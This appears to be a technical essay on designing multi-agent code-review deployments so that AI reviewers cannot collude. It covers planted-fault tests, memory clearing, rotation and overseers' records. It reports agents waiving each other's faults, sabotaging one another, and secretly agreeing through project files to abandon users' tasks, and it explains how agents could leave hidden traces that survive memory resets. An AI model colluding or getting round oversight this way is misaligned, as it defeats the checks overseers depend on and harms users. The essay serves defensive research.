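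Shared training is a harder problem for the checkers because two copies of one model may overlook the same faults. The operator can give A the same kinds of planted fault under B's name and under an unfamiliar agent's name. If A passes more of the faults under B's name, a shared blind spot cannot explain the difference. The operator must now estimate both pass rates, so it needs about 110 faults under each name to distinguish a rate of 15% from one of 5%.

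If A passes both sets equally often, it may have a blind spot, or training may have taught it to be lenient with everyone. The operator can then run a separate test, telling A that a fault is present and asking A to find it. If A finds faults it passed in ordinary reviews, it was probably able to see them during those reviews, although the hint may have made it look harder.

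## Choosing episode length, memory and pairing for a deployment

Eric Drexler argued in a short section of *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, that collusion among AI systems is fragile and that designers can readily avoid it. He wanted people to be able to use several "oracles", highly capable systems that only answer questions, to check each other's answers without trusting any one of them. An operator with two checkers has the same problem on a smaller scale.

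### Drexler's conditions

Drexler lists five conditions that help actors collude:

- There are few of them.
- They can succeed even if some refuse to join.
- They are alike, for example in their histories and objectives.
- They make repeated decisions and can see each other's actions.
- They all know that these conditions hold.

Reversing each condition disrupts collusion. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) restates the argument and adds a sixth condition, free communication, whose opposite is communication through a few limited channels.

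Two of the original five concern memory and repetition. Drexler's remedy for both is to apply a fixed copy of a system to one problem after another, so that it makes each decision without knowing about the earlier ones. He thought designers would find this natural anyway. Many agent products have since done the opposite, giving agents notebooks and shared folders. He does not discuss whether the same systems should keep meeting.

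The theory of repeated games supports much of this, but a fixed copy still has the habits it learned in training, which may include leniency. Cahyono notes that adding sellers reduced collusion in Keppo and colleagues' markets, but not steadily.

The second condition suggests assigning several critics to each answer, which rotation and clearing do not do. If any one critic can expose a fault, collusion fails unless they all join in, whereas with a single critic it only requires that critic to stay silent.

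Critics object that systems much more capable than their designers would find a way to cooperate if they all gained from it, whatever arrangement the designers had chosen. Drexler replies that such systems would also see collusion as risky, because they would realise that some of the others are unlike them and have the job of exposing deception. He agrees with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that the case for robust collusion rests on many unstated assumptions. Some people who accept Drexler's argument for large, varied groups still expect two very capable systems to collude if they face only each other.

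Copies of one model are a more immediate problem. A copy may treat another copy's choice as tied to its own, which leaves it no reason to act against the other copy. One general model now often fills every role in a team, whereas Drexler pictured many specialised systems. A cautious designer would count all copies of a model as a single source of opinion.

Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team that meets several of Drexler's conditions for collusion. A thousand agents running one model reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, using a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. But they wrote the proof in Lean, which checks every step automatically, so no agent could rely on a lenient colleague to accept a faulty proof. Where a program can do the checking, a deployer does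 not need agents to review each other, and they have little opportunity to trade favours.

### Seven choices

Most code still needs a reviewer's judgment. The table lists seven choices for such work, roughly in the order a deployer should consider them.

| Choice | Strength of evidence | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair rules that agents cannot follow, and rewards for waiving them | Strong, but from one kind of task | Engineering work, longer inputs | The operator may not find the cause |
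| Clear memory fully | Strong, but from the same task | Lost knowledge of the work | Copies survive, or the reward rebuilds the habit |
| Separate task knowledge from records about partners | Indirect | Someone has to review the notes | A note about code can identify its author |
| Rotate partners and clear partner records | Good for learning sellers, mixed for language models | More testing per pair | Agents share a log or a trained habit |
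| Vary the models | Mixed | A second supplier, perhaps a weaker reviewer | The new model may be more lenient |
| Do not rely on an announced end date | Good for several models, in abstract games | Almost none | Agents may still plan around the date |
| Keep overseers' records longer than agents' | Reasoning, not experiment | Storage and privacy | Agents may gain access to the records |

### Rules and rewards that agents can satisfy

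Before deploying a review rule, an operator can ask new agents to apply it to work that the operator knows is sound. If they can comply only by rejecting that work, as in Cahyono's experiment, they must choose between obeying the rule and earning. The operator should then make the evidence available and add a "cannot verify" option that sends the work to a person without penalizing the reviewer. A similar option sharply reduced cheating by two OpenAI models in Zhong and colleagues' impossible coding tasks.

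The evidence should reach the reviewer automatically. In a small trial, Cahyono let GPT-6-Luna agents bid up to 30 points for a partner's complete log, under rules that made it best to bid what the log was worth to them. New agents bid 10.8 points on average, agents that had worked for the reward but not yet colluded bid 6.8, and agents that had colluded bid 7.2. Working for the reward seems to have made agents value complete evidence less, even before they colluded. Experienced reviewers may therefore skip a log if opening it takes extra steps or uses a limited budget.

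Raising the fine is a poor substitute for fixing an unworkable rule, because a penalty above Cahyono's 10 points would have rewarded agents for rejecting good work. Once a rule is workable, software should enforce it, for instance by blocking acceptance until the reviewer has opened the log. Cahyono cites an experiment in simulated markets in which a rule against collusion was unreliable when only stated in the prompt but worked when the experimenters enforced it.

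The deployer may also need to change the reward. The two checkers can trade favours because each earns points when the other passes its work. If the deployer instead rewards them for work that passes later tests, a lenient review from one no longer benefits the other. However, later tests give a slower and noisier signal, and some faults take months to appear.

### How much to clear, and what it costs

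Collusion survived eight of the nine partial deletions that Cahyono tried, so an operator who clears memory should clear all of it. Deleting the transcripts may not be enough. AAIF points out that a deleted conversation's contents can remain in a summary, an extracted profile, a cache or a shared store. It also describes GateMem, a benchmark that tests shared memory for usefulness, access control and forgetting. None of the approaches that GateMem's developers evaluated did well on all three.

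An operator should therefore test whether each reset worked. It can give a cleared agent and a new agent the same work to review, with planted faults and the old partner's name on it, then compare how many faults each approves. If the cleared agent is more lenient, some record of the old partner has probably survived.

The effect of a single reset will not last if the reward still favours collusion. Cahyono's DeepSeek pairs were colluding again within five rounds, so a weekly reset would leave a similar pair that interacts often colluding for most of the week.

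Clearing memory does more harm when agents build more on earlier work. Martin reports that in the first attempts to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. A platform solved the problem by recording which statements were proved and which were ready to work on. An operator who deletes this kind of record could stop a large project altogether.

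Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities gives a rough measure of how much a shared record helps agents within one run. Forty-five agents sharing a forum found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), or about ten per million tokens. Agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million.

Much of that difference came from where the agents searched. The separate agents were told to search only the core code, while about half of the group's finds were elsewhere. In the core code alone, the group made about five finds per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. The agents with a forum also built tools and specialised, which may matter more in longer projects.

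The experiment did not carry memory from one session to the next, so it does not show how much saved notes help a review service. The service can measure this itself by withholding the notes from a random half of reviews and comparing the faults caught, the time taken and the tokens used. Clearing the notes may even prove better, since Liang and colleagues found that an agent can do worse with its own notes than with no memory.

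### Keeping knowledge of the code

An operator can preserve more useful information in a memory reset by keeping agents' notes about the work and removing their notes about each other. Cuadros and colleagues divide memory into four layers: an agent's own role and habits, lessons for the whole group, an archive, and the current state of a project. A review service could keep the group lessons and project state through a reset, and move anything about a partner to an archive that only people can read. Some software already makes part of this separation. According to AAIF, the agent framework LangGraph stores the state needed to resume a task separately from the facts that later tasks can use.

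Suppose A's notebook contains the line "B's payment changes are fine, skip the slow tests." A useful replacement would be "The payment tests take 40 minutes, so start them before reading the code." This keeps what A learned about the tests and drops the favour to B. The new note should also record who wrote it, when, and under what conditions it applies, since a lesson can do harm if it is used where those conditions don't hold.

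In the design that Cuadros and colleagues prefer for lessons that need judgment, a person or committee approves each shared entry. When an entry is corrected, the old version stays on file so that an overseer can trace what agents read earlier. Cuadros and colleagues acknowledge that approval is a bottleneck and can introduce the operator's biases. Their own system held only 12 event records and eight principles when they described it, far fewer notes than ten busy reviewers would write, and it still produced a fabrication after they had introduced the approval process.

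The separation breaks down if each part of the code belongs to one agent, because a note about the payment module is then also a note about its author. Agents can easily end up dividing the code this way. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a game, the typical agent running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview wrote most of the code in its own files. An operator may have to rotate authors across the code as well as reviewers, which loses some expertise.

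### Rotation, clearing and variety

Rotation allows agents to keep records for longer without making collusion stable. If each checker's record of a report survives from one round to the next with probability s, δs replaces δ in the earlier condition for private grudges in a pool of N agents:

N−1 ≤ [δs/(1−δs)]·(R−P)/(T−R).

With the checkers' payoffs and δ = 0.98, a fixed pair can sustain leniency if records last at least about two rounds on average. In a rotating pool of ten, records must last at least about twelve. An operator who deletes records after six rounds on average would therefore remove the incentive to be lenient in the rotating pool but not in the fixed pair. If every agent can read a log of past reports, the pool again needs records to last only about two rounds.

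Software should pick the reviewer at random after the author submits the work, so that the author cannot tailor it to a friendly reviewer. In Martin's team, one lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers. If such an agent also assigned reviews, it would have a continuing relationship with every reviewer and could restore the pairings that rotation was meant to break up.

Developers should also rotate partners during training, because rotation that starts at deployment can come too late, as it did for the sellers with hidden prices in Arslan and colleagues' study. The main drawback of rotation is that the overseer has many more pairs to test.

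Varying the models gives less dependable protection. In Cahyono's rewarded pairs, a newcomer from another developer sometimes brought collusion back faster than a copy of the same model did. An operator should therefore test each model separately for leniency before adding it to the pool.

Using a variety of models may help more against conventions that agents can form without shared history. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents running the same model gave a new code branch the same name. Copies of a model might just as easily make the same guess about which faults to waive. Similarity does not always help them cooperate, though. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

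### End dates and overseers' records

An announced end date helps with planning but should not count as a safeguard against collusion, because some models cooperate until the last round. Martin's software sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time remaining, which is a sensible way to manage a long job. But a short contract is not a good reason to keep fixed pairs and permanent notes.

Overseers need records that go back further than the agents' own. Suppose an operator plants five faults a week in the work of one pair. It will then need almost nine weeks to plant the 43 faults required to distinguish an honest pair from a moderately lenient one. If it keeps records for only 30 days, it will have lost about half of the evidence by then.

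The records should show which agent reviewed each change, which notes it had loaded, and what it decided. AAIF adds that an operator investigating a bad result has to know where a stored item came from, when an agent wrote it, and whether a newer one had already replaced it. Agents should not be able to read these records, which would give them the shared history that clearing memory was meant to remove. Keeping the records for a long time also exposes private code and personal data to a later leak.

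### Records outside official memory

Agents can also learn about earlier interactions from the files they work on. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same program and told each to convert it to a different programming language, without telling it about the others. The agents soon began to sabotage each other. In many of the runs that ended peacefully, they arranged a truce by leaving apologies in text files and commit messages (the short descriptions that accompany code changes).

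Most of this was welcome, and the agents often asked a person to intervene. But in several runs with Mythos 5, the agents used ordinary project files to agree among themselves on a performance contest between the languages, and the losers kept the deal by giving up the tasks their users had set.

Two checkers could leave each other similar traces in tickets or code comments. An agent with internet access could use any website that accepts posts, and clearing its notebook would not delete the post.

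Limiting an agent's connections makes such records easier to find. Martin's agents had no internet access and could reach only the model, a code repository and a database, all through one gateway. An operator can clear the database but not the repository, because the repository holds the product. The operator can hide authors' names and commit messages from reviewers, but reviewers may need the explanations in those messages.

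### A code-review service with ten agents

A hypothetical service shows how these choices combine. Ten copies of one model write code and review each other's work. Each submits 20 changes a week, and one in five has a serious fault, so 40 of the 200 weekly changes are faulty. An honest reviewer misses 28% of these faults, the same rate as the best agent in Yang and colleagues' test.

| Setting | Default | Revised |
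|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Long test logs arrive cut short | Complete logs, with a "cannot verify" option |
| Authors' reward | Points when the reviewer passes the work | Points when the work survives later tests |
| Pairing | Five fixed pairs | Random reviewers, drawn after submission |
| Models | Ten copies of one model | Five copies each of two models |
| Reviews per change | One | Two, one by each model |
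| Deployment episode | One week | One review |
| Notes | Private notebooks and a shared folder, never cleared | Approved notes about the code, without names |
| End date | The contract's end date appears in every prompt | Prompts give only task deadlines |
| Overseers' records | 30 days | One year, hidden from the agents |

The next table gives the expected number of faults that pass each week. In the middle column, only the pairing changes. The last column assumes that the second model is honest and equally accurate, and that the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.25. Gorbett and colleagues measured about the same correlation for written answers.

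| Behaviour of the original model's copies | Default | Random reviewer only | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All review honestly | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| One pair waives each other's faults | 17 | 12 | 5 |
| Every copy waives every fault | 40 | 40 | 11 |

Rotation removes most of the harm from a private arrangement, because the two partners review each other's work only one time in nine. It does not change a habit that all the copies learned in training. Adding a review by a second model addresses both problems and also catches honest mistakes, but it raises the number of reviews from 200 to 400 a week. If both models had learned the same leniency, all 40 faults would still pass.

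A service that cannot afford this could send a random quarter of its changes, 50 a week, for a second review. It would get only a quarter of the reduction in faults, but it would quickly detect a general habit of waiving faults. Those 50 changes contain about ten faults. If the first model waives everything, the second will catch about seven that the first let through, compared with one or two if both are honest.

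Planted faults can then show whether particular reviewers are lenient. If the operator plants 20 easy faults a week and both models review each one, it can test each model as a whole in just over two weeks and each individual reviewer in about eleven weeks. Under the default settings, the operator would have deleted more than half of the evidence on individual reviewers by then.

The operator can make the changes in stages. Complete logs, the "cannot verify" option and longer records for overseers take fairly few resources and let reviewers keep all their knowledge of the code. Before clearing the old notes, the operator should save a copy for its overseers and run the comparison with and without the notes. If reviewers catch clearly more faults with their notes, the operator can put more effort into separating what they know about the code from what they know about each other. If the notes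 make no difference, the operator can delete them all.
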